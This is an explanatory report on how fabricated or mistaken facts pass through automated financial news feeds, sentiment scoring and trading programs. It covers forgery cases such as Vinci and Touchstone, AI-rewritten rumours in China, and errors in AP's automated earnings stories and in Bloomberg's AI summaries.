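# False facts in automated financial news and their effect on markets

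## How automated financial news reaches a trade

Financial news agencies such as Bloomberg, Reuters and Dow Jones sell reports on companies, economies and governments to banks, funds and other traders. Programs now pull figures out of company announcements, write short summaries, score a text as good or bad news for a particular share, and buy or sell on the score, often before anyone has read the item. A fabricated fact, meaning a specific claim in a news item that no genuine source supports, moves through these channels as fast as a true one.

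The table follows a single announcement, say a company's quarterly results, from the company to the share price.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Rough time | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original document | A company's or official body's decision | Press release, filing or web post | Often scheduled in advance | The issuer; the distributor that carries the release |
| Speed desk, the newsroom team for fast headlines | The document | A few selected facts | Seconds to about a minute | The journalist, by calling the issuer |
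| Alert, a one-line headline | The selected facts | A message on traders' screens | Immediate; the full story follows minutes later | Editors; the issuer, once it sees the alert |
| Machine-readable feed and scores | Headline or full text | Structured data and numbers | Milliseconds to a third of a second | The vendor; the client's own filters |
| Repetition | The alert | Broadcasts, posts, further articles | Seconds to hours | Each outlet that repeats it |
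| Trader or program | Text, scores, current prices | An order to buy or sell | Milliseconds to minutes | The trader; limits built into the program |
| Price | Orders | A new price | From milliseconds after release | The exchange, which can order a pause in trading (a trading halt) |

### From the release to the headline

Companies increasingly post announcements on their own websites, sometimes before sending them to a press-release wire and sometimes instead of it. *News Briefs*, a product sheet from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which distributes Reuters news to traders, gives this as a reason for using software to watch company sites. According to LSEG's sheet for another product, *Headlines Direct*, Reuters began capturing Chevron's fourth-quarter results from Chevron's website at 09:47, nearly an hour and a half ahead of its rivals.

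A French enforcement case documents in unusual detail what happens next at a news agency. The AMF's *Décision de la commission des sanctions du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), a ruling by France's market regulator against Bloomberg, describes the speed desk as a service that extracts financial information from press releases and other sources and publishes it in real time as flashes or alerts. At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, the three journalists on Bloomberg's Paris desk received a forged release in which the construction group Vinci appeared to admit serious accounting irregularities and dismiss its finance director. Two of them published from 16:06:04 onwards, and the AMF found that they had verified nothing first. Vinci's shares fell 18.28%. One minute is probably too short to reach a company's press office by phone, so a desk working at this pace has to judge a document mostly by how it looks.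 Software now helps with the extraction too, and Reuters has a tool that suggests facts for its journalists to publish.

Traders have only the alert for some minutes after it appears. *Real-Time News* (2020), a client guide from Refinitiv, the data company that LSEG later bought, describes the normal sequence for Reuters stories. The alert is a short sentence in capital letters. A "newsbreak" of two to four paragraphs follows 5 to 20 minutes later and puts the facts in context, and a longer update comes 20 to 30 minutes after that. If an alert contains a substantial error, the journalist files a new one that begins with CORRECTED and gives the wrong figure in brackets. The new alert has a different identifying code, so a program that tracks stories only by their codes could miss the correction. Reuters withdraws a story that is too flawed to correct.

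Some items reach clients with no journalist involved. LSEG's News Briefs are company announcements summarised by a language model, a program trained on text to write, summarise or classify it. LSEG says there are more than 1,700 per business day. Each brief links to the original document or names it, and carries the code GAICON, which means that a model wrote it "without human review". The briefs arrive inside the ordinary Reuters News packages, where the code is the simplest way for a program to distinguish them from a reporter's work. LSEG's *Reuters Super Summaries* describes a second product that also uses AI to write up company news, but Reuters journalists and editors oversee every item before publication.

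### Headlines turned into numbers

A trading program can use news that isn't formatted for human readers. LSEG's *Machine readable news and quantitative data* offers delivery times from under 3 milliseconds for the fastest headline feed to a day for bundled news with all its updates. The fastest feed goes straight to a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey, where clients can connect their own machines.

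Many clients also buy news analytics, software that converts each item into machine-readable scores. According to LSEG's developer guide, each company in an item gets a relevance score from 0 to 1, along with the probabilities that the news is positive, neutral or negative. A routine filing by Nomad Technologies, a company listed in Hong Kong, got a relevance score of 1.0 and probabilities of 0.16, 0.74 and 0.10, so the system classed it as neutral. Another field counts similar recent items. None of the fields in the guide estimates whether the item is true.

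There is good evidence that traders act on such scores and not only on the news behind them. The two effects are hard to separate because an important article tends to get a high score and to move the price anyway. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) separates them using data from RavenPack, a vendor whose software scores Dow Jones articles about 300 milliseconds after publication. RavenPack had improved its software over the years and run the newer versions on old articles, so the economists could find articles that the version in use at the time had marked as highly relevant to a company but the better version marked as barely relevant. These articles contained little that should have moved the share price, but prices moved in the direction of the score and corrected after 30 seconds. The later version of the paper (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2018) describes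 these distortions as small. An accurate article can therefore still produce a false signal, though in this sample the effect was brief and minor.

### Repetition, the order and the price

Other media repeated the Vinci story soon after Bloomberg's headlines. Repetition also feeds back into automated systems, because some vendors score public posts as well as agency news. LSEG, for example, sells a feed called MarketPsych that turns global news and social media into more than 50 sentiment scores, updated every 60 seconds (LSEG, 2026). When many accounts copy a claim from one alert, they can move such a score a long way.

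The last step before a trade is a trading signal, a number or instruction that tells a fund or program to buy or sell. The rule that produces it can be very simple. In *News-based trading strategies*, Feuerriegel and Prendinger (2018) calculate a sentiment score S(A) for each announcement A and set a positive and a negative threshold. The program buys if S(A) is above the positive threshold, sells short (sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) if it is below the negative one, and otherwise ignores the announcement. They tested the rule on German company disclosures from 2004 to mid-2011, which they chose partly because executives must authorise each text and the financial regulator checks its quality. The rule doesn't check whether an announcement is true. Such a check was hardly needed for these disclosures, but on an open feed of headlines the same rule would also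 trade on a forged story if its score crossed a threshold.

More elaborate systems add steps but still do not check whether the news is accurate. For example, the procedure in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) matches each article to one company, discards repeated coverage, scores the text, ranks the shares each day and limits the size of positions according to trading costs. It also prevents the program from acting on news before it was public. Trading agents, which are language-model programs that read information and place trades themselves, can in principle check accuracy.

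A fund that pauses to verify news before trading gives up most of what it hoped to earn on true items, in exchange for protection against a rare false one. In *Warp Speed Price Moves*, Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) examined trading after company results in 50 heavily traded American shares. When Apple reported on 30 July 2020, the first trades came 15 milliseconds after the announcement, and there were more than 800 within the first second. The economists then simulated a trader who bought or sold according to whether earnings had beaten forecasts. Over 2008–2020 this trader earned an average of 0.72% per trade at the prices on offer. With a delay of five seconds, which is too short to telephone anyone, the gain shrank to 0.41%, and with longer delays it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. From 2016 onwards, even the immediate trade earned no reliable profit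 after costs.

### Where a false fact comes from

The first source of false facts is forgery. On 25 August 2000 a press-release distributor, Internet Wire, issued a false statement that the technology company Emulex was under investigation, had lost its chief executive and would restate a profit as a loss. According to the SEC (2000), the American securities regulator, a former employee of the distributor had e-mailed the statement under an alias. A news service ran a headline at 10:13. The share price fell by almost $61 in 16 minutes, until Nasdaq halted trading.

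False news can reach markets by mistake. In December 2015 the Financial Times had prepared two stories for a European Central Bank meeting, one for each likely decision, and published the wrong one because of an editing error. Automated feeds posted it to Twitter at the same moment, according to the newspaper's correction, quoted in Talking Biz News' *FT admits reporting mistake on European interest rates*. The euro jumped from $1.0542 to $1.0611, according to Business Standard's *Mistaken FT tweet causes currency market flurry* (2015), a rise of about 0.65%. The bank cut its rate minutes later.

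A language model can also invent a fact by hallucinating, which means writing a fluent statement that its source material does not support. Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025. One article that March correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary above it gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times count of at least three dozen corrected summaries that year. Bloomberg replied that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards (The Washington Times, 2025). Both figures can be right, and neither measures the effect on prices.

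Finally, a story that was once true can mislead when it reappears as new. In 2008 a six-year-old report of United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced, and traders took it for new. Automated novelty checks can miss such stories. By default, LSEG's analytics count similar items over five periods, the longest of which is seven days. If an old article reappears after a month with a fresh time stamp, the system finds no match in that window and treats the article as new.

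The evidence on these origins is uneven. Many of the best-documented market moves on false news involved no generative AI. The Emulex case dates from 2000, the false tweet about a White House explosion that briefly lowered American share prices from 2013, the Financial Times error from 2015 and the Vinci case from 2016. All of them came years before newsrooms had language models that could write a usable summary. These cases are evidence of how markets respond to a false headline, whatever its source, but not of how often a model will produce one.

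### Measuring the effect on a price

Shares move all day for many reasons, so the size of a fall after a false headline is not by itself the effect of the headline. Economists use an event study, a measurement of how a price moved around a news item compared with how it would normally have moved. The common benchmark is the market model, which estimates from a share's past how closely it follows the market as a whole:

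expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, the part of the price change that general market movements do not explain.

Suppose a share has α = 0 and β = 1.25, and the market falls 0.8% on the day of a false report. The model predicts a fall of 1%, but the share falls 5%, an abnormal return of −4 percentage points. The next day the company denies the report, and the share rises 3.5% when the model predicts a rise of 0.5%, an abnormal return of +3 points. This is a reversal, in which a price moves back towards its earlier level after the news that moved it proves false. Here the reversal is three-quarters complete, with about one point of the loss still in the price.

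Many studies use a simpler benchmark, subtracting the return of an index fund. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) does this for 1,079 headlines from 2026 about ten American shares, which gives a sense of how ordinary news affects prices. By the next day's close, shares had moved 0.92% relative to the fund in the direction of the news after headlines on earnings or company forecasts, and 0.36% after other headlines. The 0.92% figure is based on only 159 events, and its statistical significance is borderline.

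Price moves can reverse after genuine news too, so reversals after false reports need a benchmark. Kargarzadeh (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, followed 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 American shares and found that the average move by the close of publication day was 2.8 times as large as the move that remained twenty days later. Prices kept drifting in the direction of the news after earnings, dividends and analysts' ratings, but reversed after product launches and changes of leadership. A reversal over several weeks is therefore weak evidence that the original report was false, or that the market discovered the error. A reversal within minutes of a denial is much stronger evidence.

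## False material at the source

A forger can introduce a false fact before any journalist or program handles the story. The forger can send a fake release to a news agency, as in the Vinci hoax, or to a press-release distributor, as in the Emulex case. A forger can also deceive a company into announcing something false. The easiest way is to post the claim on a social network or an investors' website, where people read it and some vendors' software scores it.

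Generative AI (programs that generate text or images on request) makes this material easier to produce. One person can now draft a plausible bank letter without having seen a real one, or turn a rumour into a dozen articles in an afternoon. AI helps much less with getting people to believe it. In most of the cases from 2023 to 2026, the forger still had to persuade somebody who could check, or find a large audience, and often managed neither. But regulators or police caught most of these cases, and forgers who escape notice may well be better at both.

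### A forged takeover bid

Christopher Woolcott, a private investor from south-east London, invented a takeover bid to try to push up the price of his shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto. Between May and November 2024 he bought just under £70,000 of the shares in his own name and those of his wife and son. He then contacted the company as "Simon Jones" of Griffon Partners, a private equity firm that did not exist, and offered £154 million, roughly double Touchstone's market value. According to *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026), he wrote from an AOL address and said malware had temporarily disabled his work e-mail.

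To make the buyer look able to pay, Woolcott forged a letter from HSBC stating that it had £217 million in an account and a £100 million credit facility. He also forged a letter from an invented solicitor at a real law firm. He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance", according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). He downloaded the logos from Google, made up the signatures and posted the papers from a stationer's shop near his home.

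The chatbot saved Woolcott some work, but better letters would probably not have helped him much, because the weak point was the offer itself. Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash bid at nearly twice the share price "too good to be true", and the company had noticed other warning signs before Baay agreed to meet the bidder's representative at a London hotel. Woolcott turned up as "Greg Thomas", put on a Boston accent, and said that his client was skiing in Switzerland.

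At the meeting he pressed for the board to announce the bid. An announcement would have been far more useful to him than a forged press release because it would have come from the company. A journalist who phoned Vinci's press office in 2016 would have learned at once that the release was false, whereas Touchstone would have confirmed that it had received an offer. Woolcott also joined an investors' group on the chat service Discord, where he planned to leak the news.

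Touchstone never announced the bid, and the share price was not affected. *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*, a statement from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, says only that he stood to benefit from any rise "had the fake takeover bid been announced to the market". Press reports put the potential gain at around £70,000. That figure assumes the share price would have doubled, which is optimistic because shares usually trade below an offer while investors doubt it will go through.

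The FCA opened its investigation in March 2025. It traced three phone numbers, each belonging to a different invented person, to one handset, and a parking payment placed Woolcott's car near the shop. He pleaded guilty on 10 September 2026 to one count of fraud and three of making a false instrument. On 10 November he received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years (FCA, *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company*, 2026). The court also ordered him to do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay just over £4,600 in costs. Colliander contrasts this sentence with the five-year prison term that the property investor Jonathan Larmore received in the United States for a fake 2023 bid for WeWork, on which he made no money.

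### Articles by the dozen

Sun Zheyuan, a private investor in China, used an AI tool to write many articles from online rumours about an Inner Mongolian producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. He posted them on Baijiahao, the publishing platform of the Chinese search company Baidu. On 28 November 2023 he posted four similar articles claiming that a boiler had failed at the company and that repairs would take at least half a year. On 30 November he posted 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged its factory. Over the same period he was trading soda-ash futures, contracts whose value follows the price of the chemical. That price would normally rise if a big producer stopped work.

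The figures come from the Sichuan securities regulator's penalty decision. *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes the decision at length.

| Date | False claim | Articles | Total reads by the next day | Reads of one leading article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Boiler failure, production halted | 4 | 2,061 | 1,749 |
| 30 November 2023 | Earthquake damage to the factory | 13 | 6,733 | 2,219 |

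Tripling the number of articles roughly tripled the readership, so the average was about 500 reads per article on both days. The reads were unevenly spread, though. On the first day, one article drew 85% of them and the other three shared 312. When each extra version costs almost nothing, an author can publish many that fail to get one that a platform's readers pick up.

The seventeen articles had fewer than 9,000 reads in total, a small audience for a national futures market. Still, some investors were worried enough to ask the company about the claims on a stock-exchange question site, and at least one of them reported Sun to the regulator's hotline. The regulator announced its penalty on 3 August 2026, confiscating his trading profit of 85,000 yuan after fees and fining him 400,000 yuan.

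The 85,000 yuan does not measure how far the articles moved the price. Sun argued that they had no real effect on the market and that his profit did not come from them. The regulator replied that fabricating futures information is illegal in itself, that he had damaged the orderly flow of information to the market, and that any profit he made from futures while spreading the false information counted as illegal gains. It did not have to show that he caused the price of soda ash to rise, so the price effect is at most an allegation.

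### "The AI wrote it"

Sun argued that the offence was trivial, that he had not been at fault, that the profit calculation was unfair, that he suffered from mental illness and had corrected his conduct, and that the investigation had exceeded its legal time limit. The regulator rejected all five arguments, none of which blamed the software.

Another blogger, Ban Keke, did blame AI in a case that the Beijing securities regulator decided in May 2026. In August 2025 Feng Pengpeng had published an article on the messaging service WeChat falsely claiming that a customer had placed large additional chip orders with a listed company. Ban rewrote it with AI and made the claims more dramatic. Ban admitted to not checking carefully but denied intending to mislead, arguing that an AI tool had generated the text. The regulator answered that someone running an account with a following should have realised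 that the article would disturb the market. It also held the exaggerations against Ban because they made the article more misleading than Feng's.

It's hard to see how the defence could have worked. Chinese securities law forbids anyone to fabricate or spread false information that disturbs the market, and Ban chose to publish. Bai Yaohua, a lawyer quoted by 金融界, argues that liability depends on what the user intended and spread, whatever technology produced the text. The tool has no legal personality, so its user is responsible for its output.

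Feng had earned 119.83 yuan and paid a fine of 200,000, while Ban had earned 173.70 yuan and paid 250,000. *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, says the law sets a fine of between 200,000 and 2 million yuan where the illegal gain is below 200,000 yuan, so both fines were at or near the minimum. Neither outlet reports any move in the company's share price.

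Some people write false market news more to attract readers than to profit from trading. On 20 May 2026 a woman surnamed Wang posted an article of about 3,000 words, written by a large language model, on the news app Toutiao. It misrepresented the securities regulator's policy and gave misleading forecasts for Chinese shares. Police in Nanbu county, Sichuan, said she wanted the income that platforms pay for traffic, and gave her an administrative penalty under public-order law. Nobody alleged that the article caused a particular price move, and a vague forecast for a whole market would be very hard to link to one.

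In the soda-ash and chip cases, people supplied the falsehood, so neither case is evidence about hallucination. Sun used software to rewrite rumours, and Ban used it to rewrite another blogger's article.

### A photograph of an explosion

On 22 May 2023, fake images of smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Who made them, and why, is still unknown. One account that posted them looked at first glance like a Bloomberg news feed, and this false identity probably misled readers as much as the images did. Twitter had recently begun selling the verification marks that had once helped readers tell real organisations from imitations.

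The Pentagon confirmed that there had been no explosion, and the tweet was soon gone. *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank strategist, who wrote the next day of "a very brief selloff in markets". His comment does not separate the image's effect from everything else that was moving prices that morning. Traders were already nervous because the American government was close to its legal borrowing limit and investors were weighing the chance of a default. Reid did not say for certain that the photo was AI-generated, only that it might have been.

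A false claim about the Pentagon can move the whole American market, whereas the one about Sun's boiler concerned one producer of one chemical. This difference in scope probably matters more than the quality of the picture. The false White House tweet of 2013 also moved prices, without an AI-generated picture.

In the same month, shares in iFlytek, a Chinese firm known for speech recognition, fell sharply after a damaging article, allegedly written by AI, circulated online. The timing makes the article a plausible cause, but without an estimate of the abnormal return, it is unclear how much of the fall the article explains.

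### Which companies attract false articles

Individual cases give little evidence of what makes a company a target. Liu and Moss (2022), in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, looked for a pattern in 125,475 articles from 2006 to 2018 on Seeking Alpha, an American website where outside authors, many using pseudonyms, publish analysis of shares. They reasoned that a false article works less well when investors can easily check it against the company's own publications, so people who write false articles should prefer companies that publish little or write obscurely.

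The study identified false articles with a method by Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, who had collected 171 fake articles that someone had paid for and 334 genuine ones by the same writers. Software scored each article's writing style, since people who are lying tend to refer to themselves less and give fewer details of time and place. The known examples were used to convert each score into a probability that the article was fake. The study excluded articles that the method could not place in either group. The method classified 2.5% of the rest, about 3,100 articles, as fake.

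This method measures signs of an intention to deceive and does not check facts. It classifies under 10% of fake articles as genuine and under 1% of genuine articles as fake. But genuine articles are so much more common that 1% of them would come to about 1,200, well over a third of everything in the fake group. The actual number could be much lower, since 1% is an upper limit. Mistakes of this kind would tend to blur differences between companies, unless the software misjudges articles about some types of company more than others.

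Liu and Moss measured how well a company informs investors by the number of forecasts its managers had issued in the past year and by the readability of its annual report. For each measure, the table shows the outcomes associated with an increase of one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between companies.

| What changes | More management forecasts | More readable annual report |
|---|---|---|
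| Chance that an article about the company is fake | −8% | −10% |
| Number of fake articles per quarter | −8% | −18% |
| Trading volume over the three days from a fake article's publication | No reliable change | −6% |
| Size of abnormal price movements over the same three days | −16% | −23% |

The percentages are relative, so an 8% reduction lowers the share of fake articles from about 2.5 in 100 to 2.3, a real but modest difference. The effects on price are larger, but they are measured by adding up squared abnormal returns, which shows how much a share moved and not whether it moved in the direction the author wanted. Liu and Moss left out articles published within two days of earnings, forecasts or major filings because they could not have separated the reaction to the article from the reaction to the company's own news.

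Published company filings can undo a false article. For example, a paid promoter of Galena Biopharma, a drug company, dismissed the managers' forecast of a 10–15% long-term market share as conservative and suggested 30%. Another author then published a rebuttal with links to the company's filings and images of them, and the shares fell by 20%. The promoter evidently expected readers to know the forecast, since he argued with it.

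The timing of the articles fits the same explanation. Fake articles peaked the day before a company announced its earnings and were back to normal within two days of the announcement. Genuine articles peaked the day after and stayed frequent for eight days. Both kinds of writer want the attention that earnings bring, but only those writing fake articles have a reason to avoid the days when investors have just received new figures. Among fake articles that didn't discuss accounting, this pattern disappeared, as did the link with forecasts and readable reports. That is good evidence that checkable accounts explain part of these patterns, since a general difference between well-run and badly run companies should have shown up whether or not the fake articles discussed accounting.

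The evidence still comes from comparing companies, and companies that write clear reports differ from others in many ways. More press coverage, for instance, was associated with a 13% higher chance that an article was fake. Most results held when Liu and Moss repeated their test within groups of similar companies, but the effect of forecasts was no longer reliable among small companies or those that few analysts follow. Touchstone, worth about £77 million when Woolcott made his offer, would probably be in those groups. The effect of a readable report still held in them. The published version, *The role of accounting information in an era of fake news* (Liu and Moss, 2025), reaches the same main conclusions.

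In *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*, the University of Colorado Boulder's summary of the research, Moss says, "Fake news authors choose firms that are hard to understand." This finding dates from before authors could have a language model write the article, so some of it may no longer apply. A model can produce a confident analysis of complicated accounts in seconds, which makes such firms easier to write about, though it can also help a sceptical reader check the claims against the filings. A detector trained on fake news written by people may also fail to recognise text generated by a model.

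### Farmland Partners

Liu and Moss open with the case of Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farmland. The case involved neither AI nor a forged document. On 11 July 2018 a Seeking Alpha author calling himself Rota Fortunae alleged that 310% of the company's 2017 earnings "could be made-up" and that it was at significant risk of insolvency. The author and his clients had shorted the stock beforehand, so they would profit if the price fell. The shares lost 39% that day. Reuters' *I regret any harm* puts the loss of market value at up to $115 million.

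The 39% fall is a raw price change, not an abnormal return, but no ordinary move in the wider market comes close to explaining a one-day fall of that size. The share price took more than two years to recover, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the American Bankruptcy Institute summarises. The company's quick denial did little good, perhaps because the article had called the company's word into question.

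Farmland Partners settled its lawsuit against the author, although Liu and Moss write that it won. A court had compelled him to reveal his name, Quinton Mathews, and in June 2021 he retracted the article, admitted that key statements in it were false and agreed to pay the company a multiple of his trading profits, according to Farmland Partners (2021). Neither side disclosed the sum. Institutional Investor's *Stunning Confessions of a Short Seller* counts seven factual inaccuracies in his statement, besides the headline about insolvency. Meanwhile, shareholders had sued the company over the article, and a court did not rule against them until April 2022, as Farmland Partners (2022) announced.

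In a separate dispute, Farmland Partners accuses Sabrepoint, a Dallas hedge fund that had paid Mathews for research, of taking part in the scheme. Sabrepoint's lawyers at Winstead (2021) said the fund was not responsible for the article or its allegations. A federal court in Colorado dismissed the claim because it had no jurisdiction over the fund. A Texas trial court then threw out a second suit, but an appeals court revived it (*First Sabrepoint Cap. Mgmt., L.P. v. Farmland Partners Inc*). In April 2025, nearly seven years after the article, the Texas Supreme Court let the suit go on but also allowed Sabrepoint to argue that the state's law protecting free speech should end it (Brewer, 2025, *Texas High Court Keeps Alive REIT's 'Short And Distort' Suit*).

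## Errors made by programs that write and summarise news

The soda-ash and chip articles were false because people fed false claims into the software. A program can also introduce errors itself when it turns a company's correct published figures into a news story.

News organisations have used two kinds of program to write and summarise news. A template program uses rules and a table of data to fill blanks in sentences that people wrote in advance. It can print only what the data and rules allow, so it makes errors when the data are wrong or a rule doesn't fit the case. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, picking something likely to come next given the source and the text so far. A clear source makes a faithful sentence likely, but the procedure doesn't tie each word to a passage in the source, so a model can start from a correct article and add a claim that isn't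 in it.

| Error | How a template produces it | How a language model produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | The data feed still holds an old date | An article mentions two events, and the model gives one event the other's date |
| Wrong figure | The feed mixes numbers that are not comparable | The model copies from the wrong row of a table, or picks the wrong calculation |
| Wrong attribution | The feed links a number to the wrong company | The model paraphrases someone's views and puts the paraphrase in quotation marks |

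A template's mistakes are easier to trace than a model's. If the feed contains a wrong number, every story that uses the number has the same error, and an engineer can find its source. A model may make a mistake in one summary but not in the next, even when the two articles are similar.

### Automated earnings stories

In July 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began publishing company earnings stories written by Wordsmith, a template program. According to a description relayed by Roush (2015) in *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*, analysts at Zacks Investment Research used regulatory filings, share prices and press releases to build a feed of the numbers the AP wanted. Wordsmith then assembled each story using rules that AP editors had helped to set. The AP's output rose from about 400 earnings stories a quarter to more than 4,000 by late 2015, according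 to Nieman Lab (2016).

According to Poynter (2015), Automated Insights, which makes the Wordsmith software, said that stories written by the software contained "far fewer errors" than journalists' stories. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because people make mistakes in tedious work like copying numbers into fixed sentences.

The best-known error came on 15 July 2015, when Netflix reported its second-quarter results. Netflix had just split its shares seven for one, so each new share was worth a seventh of an old one. The profit of $26.3 million came to 6 cents per new share. The AP's story compared this with a forecast of 32 cents, which analysts had calculated per old share, and reported in its headline that Netflix had missed forecasts. According to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, other outlets used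 the forecast for the new shares, 4 cents, and correctly reported that Netflix had beaten it. The Los Angeles Times and CNBC were among the outlets that carried the AP's version.

The same mismatch produced another false claim, that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year. Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out that they had doubled. Doubling a price and dividing it by seven leaves 2/7 of the original, so a correct calculation using two prices that were not comparable showed a fall of 71%.

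The AP did not know the cause of the error that day. Talking Biz News later attributed it to data that did not reflect the split. A reporter might have questioned how a company growing so fast could have lost 71% of its value, but Wordsmith had no rule for questioning the figure. People also made mistakes about the split. In *Correction*, the AP technology writer Liedtke amended a story from the same day that had put the split in the previous week. The wrong date was a smaller error than the template's, which presented good results as bad.

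To measure whether the AP's automated stories affect trading, the economists Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied companies that the AP had started to cover only when it automated. Of the companies in the automated stories, 57% had received no AP coverage before. In an early version of the study, trading volume rose by an average of 38% for the newly covered companies, according to IR Magazine's *Automated earnings coverage leads to trading volume increase, says report* (2017). The extra trading lasted three to four days after a story, according to comments by deHaan that Talking Biz News reproduced.

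The stories contained only information that the companies had already published, so the publicity alone seems to have caused the extra trading. The economists thought this trading most likely came from private investors. They found no evidence that prices adjusted to the results any faster or more slowly.

### Bloomberg's AI summaries

Bloomberg's AI summaries went live on 15 January 2025, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg debuts GenAI news summaries*. A language model wrote three bullet points for the top of each new story by Bloomberg's journalists, and Bloomberg specialists assessed the bullets to improve the model. Some traders evidently relied on them. The TRADE's *Bloomberg launches gen AI summarisation tool for news* quotes one who trades on news events praising the bullets for letting him "quickly grasp the essence of complex stories".

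By 29 March Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen summaries. Most of the known errors are small, such as the wrong timing for the broader tariffs. The Washington Times found that a summary of an article about the sale of steel mills wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposed to the mill owner's plans. The model may have supplied the position that unions usually take on such sales, but nobody has published an explanation. Notes to an episode of the podcast Jawbreaker mention a summary that gave incorrect figures because it confused actively and passively managed funds.

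In each of these cases, the people and organisations were real, but the model misstated a link between them. Such an error is hard to spot without reading the article, and the summary is meant to save readers from doing that. Bloomberg also removed a tariff summary because it gave no source for its claim about when the tariffs would begin, though the date may have been right.

Bloomberg's statement that 99% of its summaries met its standards seems hard to reconcile with only 36 corrections. The company did not say how many summaries it published. If it published 1,000 a day, 1% would be about 730 substandard summaries over the 73 days from 15 January to 29 March, though this estimate depends heavily on the assumed daily number.

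| Summaries per day (assumed) | Substandard per day at 1% | Over 73 days | 36 corrections as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | about 37 | nearly all |
| 1,000 | 10 | 730 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 3,650 | 1% |

The first row is unlikely. Bloomberg said it published thousands of articles a day, and InPublishing's *Investors harness Bloomberg's expanded AI tools to discover and summarize news* gives the figure as over 5,000. If most of them carried a summary, Bloomberg corrected only a few per cent of the substandard summaries.

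That need not mean hundreds of false summaries stayed online. In the fuller statement reproduced in Siegler's *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*, Bloomberg explains that journalists can remove a summary before or after publication, so some of the failing 1% may never have reached a reader. A summary can also fail an editorial standard because it is clumsy or leaves out the main point, and an editor would not usually issue a correction for that. But 36 was a minimum count, and some errors probably went unnoticed. Bloomberg also said that 99% "currently" met its standards, so the failure rate could have been higher in January.

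According to Digiday's *From fringe to frontline*, Financial Times editors review AI summaries before publication, and the newspaper planned at the time to extend them to about 5% of its articles.

Bloomberg expanded its use of models in November 2025, when it began adding bullet points to articles from other news sources. It also introduced a summary of recent news about a company, which draws on many articles, groups the news by topic and links to the sources. The links make errors easier to catch, but a model summarising many articles has more events and dates to confuse, and Bloomberg's editors have no control over what other publishers print.

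AI CERTs' *Bloomberg boosts News Tech summarization flexibility* dates the introduction of ASKB to February 2026. ASKB answers questions in ordinary language on the Bloomberg Terminal, Bloomberg's data service for traders. Bloomberg's *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026), a press release of 15 October, announced that it was generally available. The 99% figure predates all of these products and does not cover them.

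### Invented quotations

A program that makes a text longer has to add material that isn't in the source, and it may invent that material. This seems to be how a false quotation from Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), appeared on Fincrime Central, a website about financial crime. O'Donoghue reports in *'Fincrime Central' website admits publishing AI-generated quotes* that an article on the site announced compulsory anti-money-laundering training for everyone working in finance, which the FCA would enforce by 2026, and quoted Rathi on why the training mattered. O'Donoghue's publication could find no source for the quotation or the announcement.

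The site's publisher, who uses the name Frederic Kahn on LinkedIn, admitted that Rathi had never said the words. He explained that he usually writes a short version and asks AI "to make it longer". He also said that he had taken both the quotation and the rule from the FCA's annual work programme. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear at which step the quotation arose. Kahn removed the quotation, then deleted the article. The site had about 4,000 followers, most of them professionals who work against financial crime, and a compliance officer could have acted on the supposed rule.

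Large newsrooms have made a similar mistake. In 2026 the New York Times corrected a story about Canada's prime minister that had included a remark the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, had not made. According to the correction, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The summary may well have reflected his views, but the same mistake with a central banker would be riskier in financial news, because traders study the exact words. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, keeps a running list of such incidents for the trade magazine Press Gazette. Several of the first cases on the list involve fake authors or writers who used AI against the rules, which are problems of honesty more than of accuracy.

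### How often models get financial documents wrong

Corrections are a poor measure of how often models make mistakes because they include only the errors somebody noticed. Researchers get a better measure by giving models documents for which the right answer is already known.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took sentences from the annual reports of large American companies and hid a number in each. The model had to restore the number from the rest of the sentence, the sentences immediately before and after it, and the report's tables with the text introducing them. This is close to what a program does when it writes an earnings story. The researchers kept only numbers that a reader could work out from the material provided, and they accepted differences of format, so "$1,230 million" matched "USD 1.23 billion".

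The best models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were accurate overall but got 10–20% of the numbers wrong when the answer took several steps to calculate. Smaller open-source models scored close to zero on the hardest calculations.

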